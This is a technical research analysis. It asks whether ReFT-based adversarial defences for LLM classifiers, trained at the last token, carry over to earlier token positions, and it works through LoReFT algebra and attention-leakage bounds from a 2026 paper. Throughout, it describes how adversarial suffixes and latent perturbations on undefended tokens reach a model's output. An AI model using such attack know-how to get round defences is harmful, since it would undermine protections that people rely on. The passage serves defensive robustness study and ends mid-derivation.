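# Do representation fine-tuning defences trained at one token position work at other positions?

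## How a hidden-state edit works, and three meanings of transfer across positions

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) adapts a large language model without changing its weights. Instead, the developer trains a small function that edits the model's internal vectors while the model processes text. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced the method in *ReFT* (2024) as a substitute for ordinary fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. Researchers have since trained such functions against an attacker, as defences meant to undo the damage that adversarial text does inside the model.

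A ReFT function acts only at chosen positions in the text, sometimes just the last token, but an attacker can target other positions. This raises the question of whether a defence trained at one token position still works at others. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for text classifiers and argues that defending the last token alone is not enough. But "works at other positions" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, works internally.

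### Hidden states and the last token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d is in the thousands for large models, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. A text of T tokens has T hidden states at every layer. Below, T also denotes the last position, and t denotes any earlier one.

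Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (a small network). Both blocks add their output to the vector that came in, so a hidden state is a running sum of everything the layers below have contributed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes attention as the part of the model that moves information. An attention head computes a value vector from each token's hidden state, takes a weighted sum of those vectors, and adds the result to the hidden state of the receiving token. Because the MLP block processes every position separately, information can move between positions only through attention.

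In a decoder-only model, which generates text from left to right, attention is causal, meaning that position t draws only on positions 1 to t. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model adds minus infinity to the attention score of every future token before converting scores into weights, which makes those weights zero. An edit to the hidden state at position 40 can therefore change what the model computes at position 41 and after, but not at position 39. The edit affects other positions only through attention in later layers, so an edit in the final layer does not affect them.

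Only the last token can attend to the whole text, so the model predicts the next token from there, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains, and classifiers built on decoders take their answer from the same position. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) builds such a classifier by replacing the matrix that normally scores every token in the vocabulary with a small classification head. A classifier by He and colleagues has a two-class head attached to the last token's final hidden state. Hugging Face's documentation for *CTRL* describes the same convention in a widely used software library. Because texts of unequal length may carry padding, the software has to find the last token in each row that is not padding.

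"The last position" means the end of the input, so its index varies with the input's length. It may be position 130 in one film review and position 480 in the next, and a module trained at the last token trains on both.

### The intervention and the LoReFT formula

*ReFT* defines an intervention as a triple ⟨Φ, P, l⟩, where Φ is a function that maps a hidden state to another of the same size, P is a set of positions, and l is a layer. After the model computes layer l, the intervention replaces the hidden state h at each position in P with Φ(h) and leaves the other positions unchanged. Later layers then compute from the edited states.

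The function and the positions are separate entries in the triple, so a Φ trained with P = {T} can be reused in a new intervention with P = {t}. The software will run it because every hidden state has the same dimension d, but that doesn't guarantee that it will work well.

The best-known choice of Φ is Low-rank Linear Subspace ReFT, or LoReFT:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is an r × d matrix whose rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The rows give r directions in the d-dimensional space, which span the edited subspace, and r is the rank of the edit. Rh is a list of the r coordinates of h along those directions. W is another r × d matrix and b is a list of r numbers; together they give Wh + b, the new coordinates that replace Rh. The bracketed term is the new coordinates minus the old ones. Multiplying it by Rᵀ, the transpose of R, gives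 a d-dimensional vector, which the module adds to h. Training sets R, W and b, which contain 2rd + r numbers in total.

The formula is based on a technique for testing what a hidden state encodes. A researcher overwrites the hidden state's coordinates in some subspace with those from a second input, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. LoReFT also overwrites the coordinates in a subspace, but it computes the new ones with a learned function of h instead of taking them from a second input.

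A small case shows the arithmetic. Let d = 3 and r = 1, with R = (0.6, 0.8, 0), W = (0, 0, 1) and b = 1. R has length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Suppose that on clean text the last token has the hidden state (3.2, 2.6, 3), and that an attack has pushed it to h = (2, 1, 3). The edit then goes as follows:

1. The current coordinate is Rh = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2.
2. The replacement coordinate is Wh + b = 3 + 1 = 4.
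3. The gap is 4 − 2 = 2, and Rᵀ turns it into the vector (1.2, 1.6, 0).
4. The edited state is (2, 1, 3) + (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (3.2, 2.6, 3).

The module restored the clean state exactly for two reasons. First, the attack pushed the state along R, the only direction in which this module can move it. The module could not have undone a push at right angles to R. Second, the clean state happened to fit the rule stored in W and b, that the coordinate along R is one more than the third number (4 = 3 + 1). Real training would find a rule that holds roughly, over many texts, at the positions used in training.

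### Tied and untied modules

*ReFT* edits the hidden states of a fixed number of tokens at the start of the prompt and a fixed number at the end. The designer can tie the modules, so that they share one function and a single intervention ⟨Φ, P, l⟩ covers every position in P at layer l. If the modules are untied, each position has its own function, trained only at that position, and ten positions need ten times as many parameters.

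Whether modules are tied affects what can count as evidence of transfer. An untied module for the third-from-last token trains only at that position, so using it anywhere else is transfer. A tied module trains on all of P together, so good performance across P is little evidence that it would work outside P. He and colleagues favour a tied defence, in which one shared module edits a suffix window, the last L positions of the input. This defence may work well without the module having transferred to any new position.

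Tying also has a drawback, because the same R, W and b are applied to hidden states that may behave quite differently from one position to the next. How much this matters in practice is an empirical question.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training means training a model on the worst inputs that a simulated attacker can find. For text this is expensive. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker cannot slide gradually from one to another and has to try out replacements. Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack inside the model, where hidden states are continuous and the search is easier. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into a lower part f, which maps a text x to hidden states, and an upper part g, which maps hidden states to an output. The objective is

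min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ) ]

Here yᵢ is the correct answer for example i, L is the loss (a penalty that grows as the output gets worse), and θ is the trained parameters. Training alternates between an inner search, which looks for the perturbation δᵢ within radius ε that raises the loss most, and an outer step, which adjusts θ to lower the loss under that perturbation. The inner search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and pulls δᵢ back to the permitted radius if it has gone too far. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, with the perturbation added to x instead of f(x).

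Casper and colleagues state explicitly that they do not assume a real attacker can access the hidden states. Their perturbations stand in for failures that developers have not yet found an input to trigger, on the hypothesis that such failures are easier to trigger by changing hidden states than by changing the input. Some of the perturbed states could not be produced by any text. The goal is robustness to attacks made of real tokens, so a defence with low loss under latent perturbation still has to be shown to work against them.

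Position enters on the attacking side as well. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, let the inner search perturb only the hidden states of the prompt and leave those of the model's reply alone. (They also study a targeted version, in which the search tries to bring about a particular bad answer instead of any error.)

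LAT-ReFT, the method of He and colleagues, puts the two ideas together. The model's own weights stay frozen, and only R, W and b train:

min over R, W, b of E[ loss on clean text + λ × (worst loss under a permitted perturbation) ]

E is the average over examples, and λ sets the weight of the adversarial part. The perturbation enters at one layer, and the ReFT edit follows at the same layer or a later one. The search may perturb only a chosen set of positions. In the main design, the module edits the same set, so it is trained at the positions where it will later be used.

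Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a common attack for testing with real tokens. Howe and colleagues use a classifier version that appends ten tokens to the text. In each of many rounds, it uses gradients to shortlist single-token swaps and keeps the best one. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of examples classified correctly before the attack that the classifier gets wrong afterwards.

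### Module transfer, downstream influence and coverage

Module transfer, the narrowest sense of the question, means applying a module trained at one position, unchanged, at another. In the three-dimensional example, the module sets the coordinate along R to one more than the third number. Suppose that clean states at some earlier position t follow a different rule, with that coordinate one less than the third number. A clean state there might be (0, 0, 1). The module replaces its coordinate of 0 along R with 2 and returns (1.2, 1.6, 1). The defence has moved the state a distance of 2 from its correct value, although no attacker had altered it.

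The rules that clean hidden states follow may differ only slightly between positions, because a causal model computes the state at position t exactly as it would if the text stopped there. The computation therefore does not treat the last token differently. The differences come from what tends to appear at the end of a text. Reviews often end with a full stop after a verdict, and a chat prompt ends with a fixed marker, whereas earlier positions hold more varied content. A module trained at T learns from the hidden states that occur there, and how far its rule extends to others depends on the model and the data.

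Downstream influence is the effect that an edit at one position has on later positions through attention. Suppose an edit at position t changes that token's value vector by a vector of length 2, and in the next layer the last token, T, gives t an attention weight of 0.3. If the attention weights don't change, the head's weighted sum at T changes by a vector of length 0.6. In practice the weights usually shift a little too, since they also depend on the hidden state at t. The edit therefore affects T even though no module acted there, but it may not help at T. An attacker's perturbation at an undefended token can reach the last token in the same way.

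Coverage depends only on which positions the module edits and which positions the attack tokens occupy, not on how the module was trained. Suppose GCG appends ten tokens to a 300-token review, at positions 301 to 310. A last-token module edits position 310 and covers one of the ten attacked tokens. A suffix window of 20 edits positions 291 to 310 and covers all ten. If the attacker puts the ten tokens at the front of the review instead, the same window covers none of them.

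A defence can have one of these properties and lack another. If a developer copies a last-token module unchanged to all 20 positions of the window, it covers every appended token. But module transfer may fail at 19 of those positions, in which case the defence writes wrong coordinates into most of the window, on clean texts as well as attacked ones. Conversely, a module's rule might hold at every position in the text, so that it would transfer perfectly, while the developer has switched it on only at T. Nine of the ten adversarial tokens then go unedited, and their effects flow into the last token in the layers above the defence.

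A module can also have full coverage but almost no influence. If it edits every position in the final layer of a classifier, it covers any attack, but only the edit at T can affect the answer. The head uses only the hidden state at T, and no attention layers remain to carry the other edits there.

A defence can give some protection against attacks at positions it doesn't cover. Tokens inserted at the front of a text can change the answer only through attention, and part of their effect passes through the hidden states at the end, where a suffix window can correct some of it. He and colleagues offer this explanation for the partial protection their window gives against some attacks placed earlier in the text. This protection depends on how perturbations travel downstream, because the module still acts at the positions where it was trained.

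A study that trains a separate module for each window length, and finds that longer windows resist attack better, measures the benefit of covering more positions. Measuring module transfer requires training a module once, freezing R, W and b, and then applying it at positions that were not in its training set.

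## What the algebra shows about reusing a last-token module at earlier tokens

He et al. write in their main text that a module trained only at the last token "does not transfer to earlier positions", and they cite two passages of their appendix. One proves a theorem about attacks on undefended tokens, which concerns coverage and downstream influence rather than reuse. The other, Proposition 1, gives a formula for how far the hidden state is from its clean value when a last-token module is applied unchanged at an earlier position t. The formula is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the main text.

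### Proposition 1 and its derivation

Let h be the clean hidden state at t and Δ the perturbation there, so that the module receives h + Δ. A perfect defence would return h. Proposition 1 gives the average squared distance by which the module misses:

E‖Φ(h + Δ) − h‖² = E‖(I − RᵀR)Δ‖² + E‖Rᵀ(W(h + Δ) + b − Rh)‖²

E averages over texts and perturbations, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. RᵀR is a projection that keeps the part of a vector lying in the edited subspace and deletes the rest. I − RᵀR keeps only the part at right angles to the edited subspace. The derivation takes four steps:

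1. Regroup the LoReFT formula as Φ(h) = (I − RᵀR)h + Rᵀ(Wh + b). The module keeps the part of h outside the edited subspace and writes new coordinates inside it.
2. Put in the attacked state: Φ(h + Δ) = (I − RᵀR)(h + Δ) + Rᵀ(W(h + Δ) + b).
3. Split the clean state in the same way, h = (I − RᵀR)h + RᵀRh, and subtract it. This leaves (I − RᵀR)Δ + Rᵀ(W(h + Δ) + b − Rh).
4. The two vectors in this sum are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. Averaging gives the proposition.

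E‖(I − RᵀR)Δ‖² is the out-of-subspace error, the part of the attack that the module cannot change. The remaining term is the in-subspace mismatch, the gap between the coordinates the module writes and those of the clean state.

For example, let R = (1, 0, 0), W = (0, 0, 0) and b = 2. This module sets coordinate 1 to 2 whatever its input. That is the coordinate's usual value at the last token, but its clean value at the earlier token is −1.

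| Position | Clean state | Perturbation | State after the edit | Squared error without the edit | Squared error with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | (2, 3, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier | (−1, 3, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 1) | 1 | 9 |
| Last | (2, 3, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 4, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier | (−1, 3, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 4, 1) | 1 | 10 |

Against a push along coordinate 1, the module repairs the last token completely but makes the error at the earlier token nine times larger. The attack and the module are the same at both positions, but the clean value differs, so the module's replacement is off by 3 at the earlier token. A push along coordinate 2 lies outside the edited subspace, so the module leaves that error of 1 in place at both positions. It also adds an error of 9 at the earlier token, as it would without any attack.

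### What the identity leaves open

The proof uses only the LoReFT formula and the fact that R has orthonormal rows. It doesn't assume that the module was trained at T or that t comes before T. The identity therefore also holds for a module with random W and b, and replacing t with T gives the error at the last token, including an out-of-subspace error there.

To show that reuse fails, He and colleagues would need to prove an inequality between the errors at the two positions. That would require facts about how hidden states and attacks differ between t and T, and the proposition contains none. In the appendix they conclude only that reuse at earlier positions "need not remain optimal", which would be true even if a module worked almost as well at t as at T.

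They also present both terms as sources of transfer error. The out-of-subspace error counts as transfer error only if it is larger at t than at T. It could be larger, because training fits R to attacks at the last token, and attacks at t may push along other directions. If the pushes have the same distribution at both positions, this error is the same at both and comes from the low rank of the edit.

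Low rank can severely limit how much of the perturbation Δ the module removes. If Δ had no preferred direction, a subspace of r dimensions would contain on average r/d of its squared length. He and colleagues use rank 64 throughout, so the edited subspace would contain 64/2048 = 3.1% of the squared perturbation in Pythia-1.4B and 64/4096 = 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. (The Pythia width of 2,048 fits the paper's reported share of trained parameters, 0.0203%, since 2rd + r = 262,208, which is 0.020% of 1.31 billion.) The module would leave about 97% of the squared error in Pythia and 98% in Llama at every token, including the last.

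However, gradient-based attacks have preferred directions, and training can align R with them. The percentages therefore apply to random noise and probably understate what a trained module can reach. Still, the same paper's comparison of ranks confirms that very low-rank modules defend poorly.

### Why doing nothing solves the stated objective

Whether a reused module "remains optimal" depends on what it was optimal for. Proposition 1 assumes that training at T solved this problem:

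min over R, W, b of E[ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖Φ(h + δ) − h‖² ]

Here h is the clean state at T, and the attacker may push it in any direction by up to ε. When r is smaller than d, a module that does nothing solves this problem, by a short argument that is not in the paper.

If W = R and b = 0, the correction Wh + b − Rh is zero, so Φ(h) = h for every h. The remaining error comes from the perturbation alone and is at most ε². No other module can lower this worst case. Since r is smaller than d, some direction is orthogonal to the edited subspace, and the attacker can use the whole perturbation budget in that direction. The out-of-subspace error alone is then ε², whatever W and b are.

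Another module can tie with doing nothing only if it leaves clean last-token states unchanged. If it moved one, the attacker could push outside the edited subspace in either of two opposite directions, and at least one would leave an in-subspace mismatch in addition to the ε². By the same reasoning, W must give no weight to anything outside the edited subspace. The new coordinates then depend only on the old ones and must equal them on all clean text. If the old coordinates vary in every direction of the subspace, the only linear rule that achieves this is to copy them, so doing nothing is the unique solution.

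The overwriting module in the table ties with doing nothing at the last token because coordinate 1 is always 2 there, so the example has no such variation. For ε = 1, both have a worst squared error of 1 at that token. At the earlier token, the overwriting module's worst squared error is 10, while doing nothing still gives 1. The example therefore proves the appendix's statement that a module optimal at T need not be optimal at t. The do-nothing module is a counterexample to the stronger claim, since it is optimal at T and just as good at every other token.

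Real training avoids this problem because LAT-ReFT minimises classification loss on both clean and perturbed hidden states. When a small perturbation flips the predicted label, a module that does nothing leaves the loss high, so training favours modules that change the hidden state. They do not have to restore the clean state h, even at T, because a perturbed state can stay far from h without raising the loss if the later layers still produce the right label.

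The classification loss also makes positions differ in a way the reconstruction formula doesn't capture, because only an edit at T reaches the classification head directly. A module trained at T might learn to move the state towards the correct side of the head's decision boundary, and the same movement at t could have a very different effect, or almost none. Low reconstruction error at t would rule out much of this problem, but high error would not prove that the answer gets worse.

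The attack in the experiments also differs from the proposition's δ, which enters directly at the module. On IMDB film reviews, He and colleagues perturb Pythia-1.4B at layer 4 and edit it at layer 12. For Llama-3.1-8B the layers are 4 and 8. Qwen-2.5-3B is the only one of the three that they perturb and edit at the same layer, 18. In the layers between attack and edit, attention can carry a perturbation from one token to later ones, so the Δ that reaches the module at T may have begun at an earlier token.

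A further difficulty is that the formula measures error relative to clean hidden states, and appended tokens have none. GCG appends ten tokens, which leave the hidden states of the original text unchanged. To apply the formula at the appended positions, one would have to choose a reference, such as the hidden states of a harmless ten-token suffix, and the size of the error would depend on that choice. The formula applies without adjustment to latent perturbations and to attacks that replace tokens in place.

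### When reuse would help

The alternative to reusing a module at t is often to leave t undefended. Without a module, the squared reconstruction error is ‖Δ‖², the sum of ‖(I − RᵀR)Δ‖² outside the edited subspace and ‖RΔ‖² inside it. The module does not change the part outside, so reuse is better, at least in terms of reconstruction error, exactly when the squared error it leaves inside the subspace is less than ‖RΔ‖².

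What remains depends on the clean misfit, c(h) = Wh + b − Rh, which is the change that the module would make to the coordinates of an unattacked state. The in-subspace mismatch has length ‖c(h) + WΔ‖, so reuse lowers the average error exactly when

E‖c(h) + WΔ‖² < E‖RΔ‖²

The attack shifts the coordinates by RΔ, while the module's replacement values are off by c(h) + WΔ. In the example, W is zero and the attack moves coordinate 1 by 1, so reuse helps if the clean coordinate lies between 1 and 3. At a clean value of 1.5, reuse cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.25, so it can be worthwhile even when it isn't optimal.

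A stronger attack makes the condition easier to meet. If the push along coordinate 1 had size 4, reuse would help even at the earlier token with clean value −1, where the squared error would fall from 16 to 9. On clean text, however, RΔ is zero, so any misfit only adds error. The same module could therefore repair part of a severe attack and still distort the representations of every ordinary text.

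Exact recovery at t has stricter requirements. The perturbation must lie entirely in the edited subspace, clean states at t must satisfy Rh = Wh + b, and the perturbation must not change W's output (WΔ = 0). In principle, a nonzero WΔ could cancel an error in the clean-state rule, but a defender cannot count on that. Training at T ensures these conditions hold at t only to the extent that hidden states and attacks at t resemble those at T. If h and Δ had the same joint distribution at both positions, the expected errors would be equal.

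The clean misfit of a trained module would be easy to measure, since it requires only running the model on ordinary text and computing Wh + b − Rh at every token. He and colleagues give no values for it. Published statistics on hidden states offer a partial substitute. Write μ(t) for the average clean hidden state at t, and suppose that the module leaves the average state at T unchanged. The average misfit at t is then

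(W − R)(μ(t) − μ(T))

A shift in the average hidden state therefore causes a systematic error at t if W − R maps that shift to a nonzero vector. Equal averages would not guarantee that the module works at t, because individual states can still depart from the rule in both directions. But a large difference in averages would suggest that the module may fail there.

### How average hidden states differ by position

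Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured this kind of shift in several language models. They fed thousands of text samples to each model and averaged the hidden states at each position across texts. They then subtracted the overall average from both the position averages and the hidden states, and compared the two sets by their largest singular values, which measure how far a set of vectors extends along its dominant direction.

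The ratio, averaged over layers, was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2, about 0.3 in BLOOM and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2, depending on the texts. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token before the first layer, whereas BLOOM and Llama 2 introduce position only inside attention. Llama 2 uses rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-3B, two of the models that He and colleagues defend, also use rotary encoding, so the large shifts in GPT-2 are weak evidence about those models.

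The ratio also depends on the layer. In GPT-2 on web text, it stays above 0.97 up to layer 8 and then falls to 0.075 at layer 12, the last. The positional shift would therefore be strong for a module in GPT-2's early layers and almost absent for one in the last layer.

Song and Zhong also found that the position averages form a smooth curve, with an estimated rank of roughly 9 to 13 even where hidden states have thousands of dimensions. Because the curve is smooth, nearby tokens have similar averages, so reuse is more likely to work there. The low rank means that W − R could respond weakly to the shift, though the training objective doesn't require it. The shift can degrade a module's edit even if the edited subspace avoids the positional directions, because W uses the whole hidden state to compute the new coordinates.

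These measurements match the question imperfectly. Song and Zhong cut text into chunks of 512 tokens for these models, so their last position always has the same index and usually falls in the middle of a passage. He et al. selected IMDB reviews of 100 to 1,000 tokens and truncated inputs to 512 tokens when they fine-tuned the classifiers. Training on such varied lengths should average out much of the effect of the index, but not the effect of the content typical of a review's end. Song and Zhong's averages over chunks do not isolate that content effect.

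More recent work also suggests that a token's absolute position matters little after the first few tokens. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) examined attention scores in models with rotary encoding. In principle, these scores should depend on the distance between two tokens and not on where the pair sits. They fitted one free parameter to each distance and measured how much more of the variation absolute position could explain. In Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over attention heads, the extra share was 0.296 for the first five tokens, 0.032 for tokens 12 to 24 (counting from 0) and 0.003 from token 200 onwards. Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-3B showed similar patterns.

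Reusing a last-token module at token 150 of a 300-token review should therefore cause little trouble from the change in position index alone. The evidence is indirect, because attention scores reflect only what the heads compare, and hidden states may differ by position in ways that don't affect those scores.

### The first token and other exceptions

The start of the text is a clear exception. Many models insert a start token there. Under causal attention, this token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state at every layer is the same whatever text follows. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed this on eight prompts. Through the middle layers, the start token's hidden state had a length of about 593 in Llama-3.2-3B and 265 in Mistral-7B, around 14 times that of a typical mid-sequence token in each model. Qwen-2.5-3B inserts no start token, so its first hidden state varies with the first word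 of the input.

Song and Zhong removed the first token before taking their measurements because it distorted the results, so their ratios don't cover the position where reuse is riskiest.

A few coordinates account for the unusual length. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that LLaMA2-7B has huge values in two of its 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest value averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median magnitude across the whole hidden state was about 0.2. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces such values mainly to the MLP block, which amplifies the affected token, together with a normalisation step, to hundreds or thousands of times the level of other tokens.

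Sun and colleagues also overwrote these values with constants, which is what the module in the table does to coordinate 1. They made the change once, at the layer where the values first appear, and let the model continue as normal:

| Change to the huge values in LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | Average accuracy on five question-answering tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
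| Replace with their own averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Replace with zero | Infinite | 36.75% |

Overwriting these values with the wrong constant ruined the model, while the right constant did no measurable harm. Setting an equal number of median-sized values to zero made no difference, so the damage came from changing those particular values. A last-token module that wrote ordinary last-token values into those two coordinates at the first token would nearly repeat the overwrite that ruined the model.

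The module can fail even if it doesn't edit those coordinates, because they can still affect the replacement value through W. Suppose W gives one of them a weight of 0.01. At an ordinary token, where the coordinate is around 0.2, this adds 0.002 to the replacement value. At the first token, where the coordinate is about 2,557, the same weight adds more than 25. Training only at ordinary last tokens does little to keep that weight small.

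These exceptions depend more on particular tokens than on fixed positions. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token to position 8 in Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, the unusual concentration of attention on it moved too. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B's huge values appear at the first full stop when there is no start token, but at the start token when the text begins with one. Sun and colleagues found them at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of" in some models, including LLaMA2-70B.

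Even the same token can have very different hidden states within one text. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop has huge hidden-state values, so a module trained on the final full stops of long reviews would normally receive ordinary ones. If that module were copied to the first full stop, its input would be unlike any in its training set. The huge values may also affect Song and Zhong's Llama 2 ratios. Their position averages for that model lie almost entirely along one direction in most layers, as they might if a few early full stops dominated the calculation.

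A suffix window includes the first token only in very short texts, such as those in PasswordMatch, an artificial task that He and colleagues use. Its clean inputs have 12 to 20 tokens and the defended window has 20, so the window covers the whole input. The shared module is therefore trained on the first token's hidden state, and its good accuracy on clean inputs is not evidence that a last-token module would work if copied there.

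## What the proofs show about attacks on undefended tokens

A developer who trains a module at the last token, T, may apply it only there. An attacker can then perturb the earlier tokens freely, and the defence depends on how much of the damage reaches T. Two theorems by He and colleagues put limits on this disturbance. Theorem 1 gives a lower limit when the module edits only T, and Theorem 2 gives an upper limit when a shared module edits every attacked token. Both concern the output of a single attention head in the layer just after the module.

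### The value path and the attention-weight path

The head has three matrices. W_Q turns the last token's hidden state into a query vector, while W_K and W_V turn every token's hidden state into a key and a value vector. The score of token t is the dot product of its key with the query, divided by √d. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights αₜ that sum to 1. The head's output at the last token is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

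o = Σₜ αₜvₜ

An attack that adds Δₜ to the hidden state at t affects this sum in two ways. Along the value path, vₜ changes by W_VΔₜ, and a fraction αₜ of that change reaches the last token. Along the attention-weight path, the key changes by W_KΔₜ, which changes the token's score and therefore the attention weights. This second effect can be large even for a token that normally has little weight. If a token's weight is 0.01 and the attack raises its score by 3, its weight becomes about 0.17 and every other token's weight falls.

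Even with the attention weights held fixed, an attack can change the output at T through the value path. Suppose three undefended tokens each have a weight of 0.1, W_V preserves lengths, and the attack pushes all three hidden states by one unit in the same direction. The output at T then shifts by 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, even if the module has restored the last token's own hidden state exactly. Three mutually perpendicular pushes would shift it by only about 0.17, and pushes in opposite directions would partly cancel, so an attacker gets a larger shift by aligning them.

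Still, 0.3 is less than the full unit that an unrepaired push at T would leave in the residual stream. Repairing only the last token can therefore remove much of the damage, but the rest arrives one layer later.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Suppose the attack perturbs the last k tokens and the module edits only T. Write ô for the head's output under attack and defence, and α̂ₜ and v̂ₜ for the corresponding weights and value vectors. Let ε_T be the largest distance from its clean value at which the module may leave the last token's hidden state, and let ‖W_V‖ be the largest factor by which W_V can stretch a vector. The theorem is

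‖ô − o‖ ≥ ‖Σ αₜW_VΔₜ‖ − E_attn − E_T

where the sum runs over the undefended attacked tokens, from T − k + 1 to T − 1. The two subtracted terms are

E_attn = Σₜ |α̂ₜ − αₜ| ‖v̂ₜ‖, over all tokens, and E_T = α_T‖W_V‖ε_T

E_attn allows for changes in the attention weights, and E_T for whatever error the module leaves at the last token. The derivation runs as follows:

1. Write the difference in outputs as Σ α̂ₜv̂ₜ − Σ αₜvₜ. Adding and subtracting Σ αₜv̂ₜ splits it into Σ αₜ(v̂ₜ − vₜ), where only the values change, and Σ (α̂ₜ − αₜ)v̂ₜ, where only the weights change.
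2. In the value part, tokens before the attack contribute nothing. Each undefended attacked token contributes αₜW_VΔₜ, because W_V is linear. The last token contributes a vector no longer than E_T.
3. The weight part is a vector no longer than E_attn.
4. The length of a sum is at least the length of one vector in it minus the lengths of the others. Applying this to the undefended tokens' contribution gives the theorem.

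These steps do not use the LoReFT formula or depend on how the module was trained. The result would hold for any defence that edits only the last token, even one that restores that token perfectly, so it is not evidence about whether the module would work if reused at earlier tokens.

### When the lower limit is above zero

If E_attn is large, the right-hand side is zero or negative. The theorem is then true but empty, since a length can never be negative. Corollary 1 gives a condition under which this doesn't happen. It assumes that all the undefended perturbations point in one direction u, so that Δₜ = δₜu with δₜ ≥ 0. It also relies on an assumption that the weights respond smoothly: the total change in the weights is at most L_α times the combined lengths of the changes in the query and the keys. Let M_V be an upper limit on the length of the defended value vectors, and define

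γ = ‖W_V u‖ × (the smallest αₜ among the undefended attacked tokens)

κ = M_V × L_α × ‖W_K‖

If the module restores the last token exactly, the corollary gives

‖ô − o‖ ≥ (γ − κ) Σ δₜ

When γ is greater than κ, the disturbance at T must grow at least in proportion to the attack. He et al. don't report γ or κ for any model, so it is unknown whether their classifiers meet this condition.

The smoothness assumption is reasonable, but L_α could be large. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020), which He and colleagues cite for this assumption, explains that ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs are unbounded. It has one when inputs are bounded, but the constant depends on their range. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) derive a local bound on attention's sensitivity that also depends on how the head distributes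 its attention, so a value that holds for one text may not hold for another.

The following arithmetic, which is not in the paper, suggests how demanding the condition is. GCG appends ten tokens, which leaves nine undefended. Their weights sum to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/9, and γ is at most ‖W_V u‖/9. A small γ makes the condition harder to meet, but small weights also make the softmax less sensitive, which allows κ to be smaller.

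To compare the two, call the smallest weight a and nudge that token's key slightly in the direction of the query q. Its weight changes at the rate a(1 − a)‖q‖/√d, and the other weights together change by the same amount in the opposite direction. L_α must therefore be at least 2a(1 − a)‖q‖/√d. Putting this into γ > κ cancels a factor of a on each side. Since 1 − a is at least 8/9, the condition requires

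M_V‖W_K‖‖q‖/√d < (9/16)‖W_V u‖

Suppose for simplicity that W_V stretches every direction equally. Then M_V is at least ‖W_V u‖ times the length of the longest hidden state, and the inequality forces every attention score to lie between −9/16 and 9/16. No token could receive more than e^(9/8), or about 3.1, times the attention of any other.

Trained heads rarely spread their attention so evenly. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) notes that on real data a few tokens tend to take most of the attention. The paper also estimates, for GPT-2 and BERT, a quantity that indicates how large scores could become for tokens of realistic length. The estimate is on the order of 100 to 1,000, which is a worst case, not a typical score, but is far above 9/16.

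An attacker could loosen the requirement by choosing a direction u that W_V stretches much more than it stretches ordinary hidden states. But a start token that takes half of the attention would tighten the requirement, lowering the factor from 9/16 to 1/9, because the softmax is most sensitive at a weight of one half. On balance, the corollary probably covers few heads in practice.

### An empty bound does not mean no leakage

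If γ is below κ, the attack may still reach the last token in full. Consider a head with two tokens, each with a weight of 0.5. The last token's value is 0 and the module restores it exactly. The earlier token's value is 1, so the clean output is 0.5. The attack raises that value to 2 and may also change how much attention the token receives:

| Weight of the attacked token after the attack | Output at T | Actual shift | Lower limit from Theorem 1 |
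|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

The theorem's lower bound is zero both when the two paths cancel and when they reinforce each other, because the theorem subtracts the whole weight change whichever way it acts. The bound is therefore the same for the worst leakage in the table as for no leakage.

For small perturbations there is a sharper tool. In one of their proofs, Castin and colleagues derive an exact first-order formula for attention. If the last token is intact, it reduces to

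change in o ≈ Σₜ αₜ [ W_VΔₜ + sₜ(vₜ − o) ]

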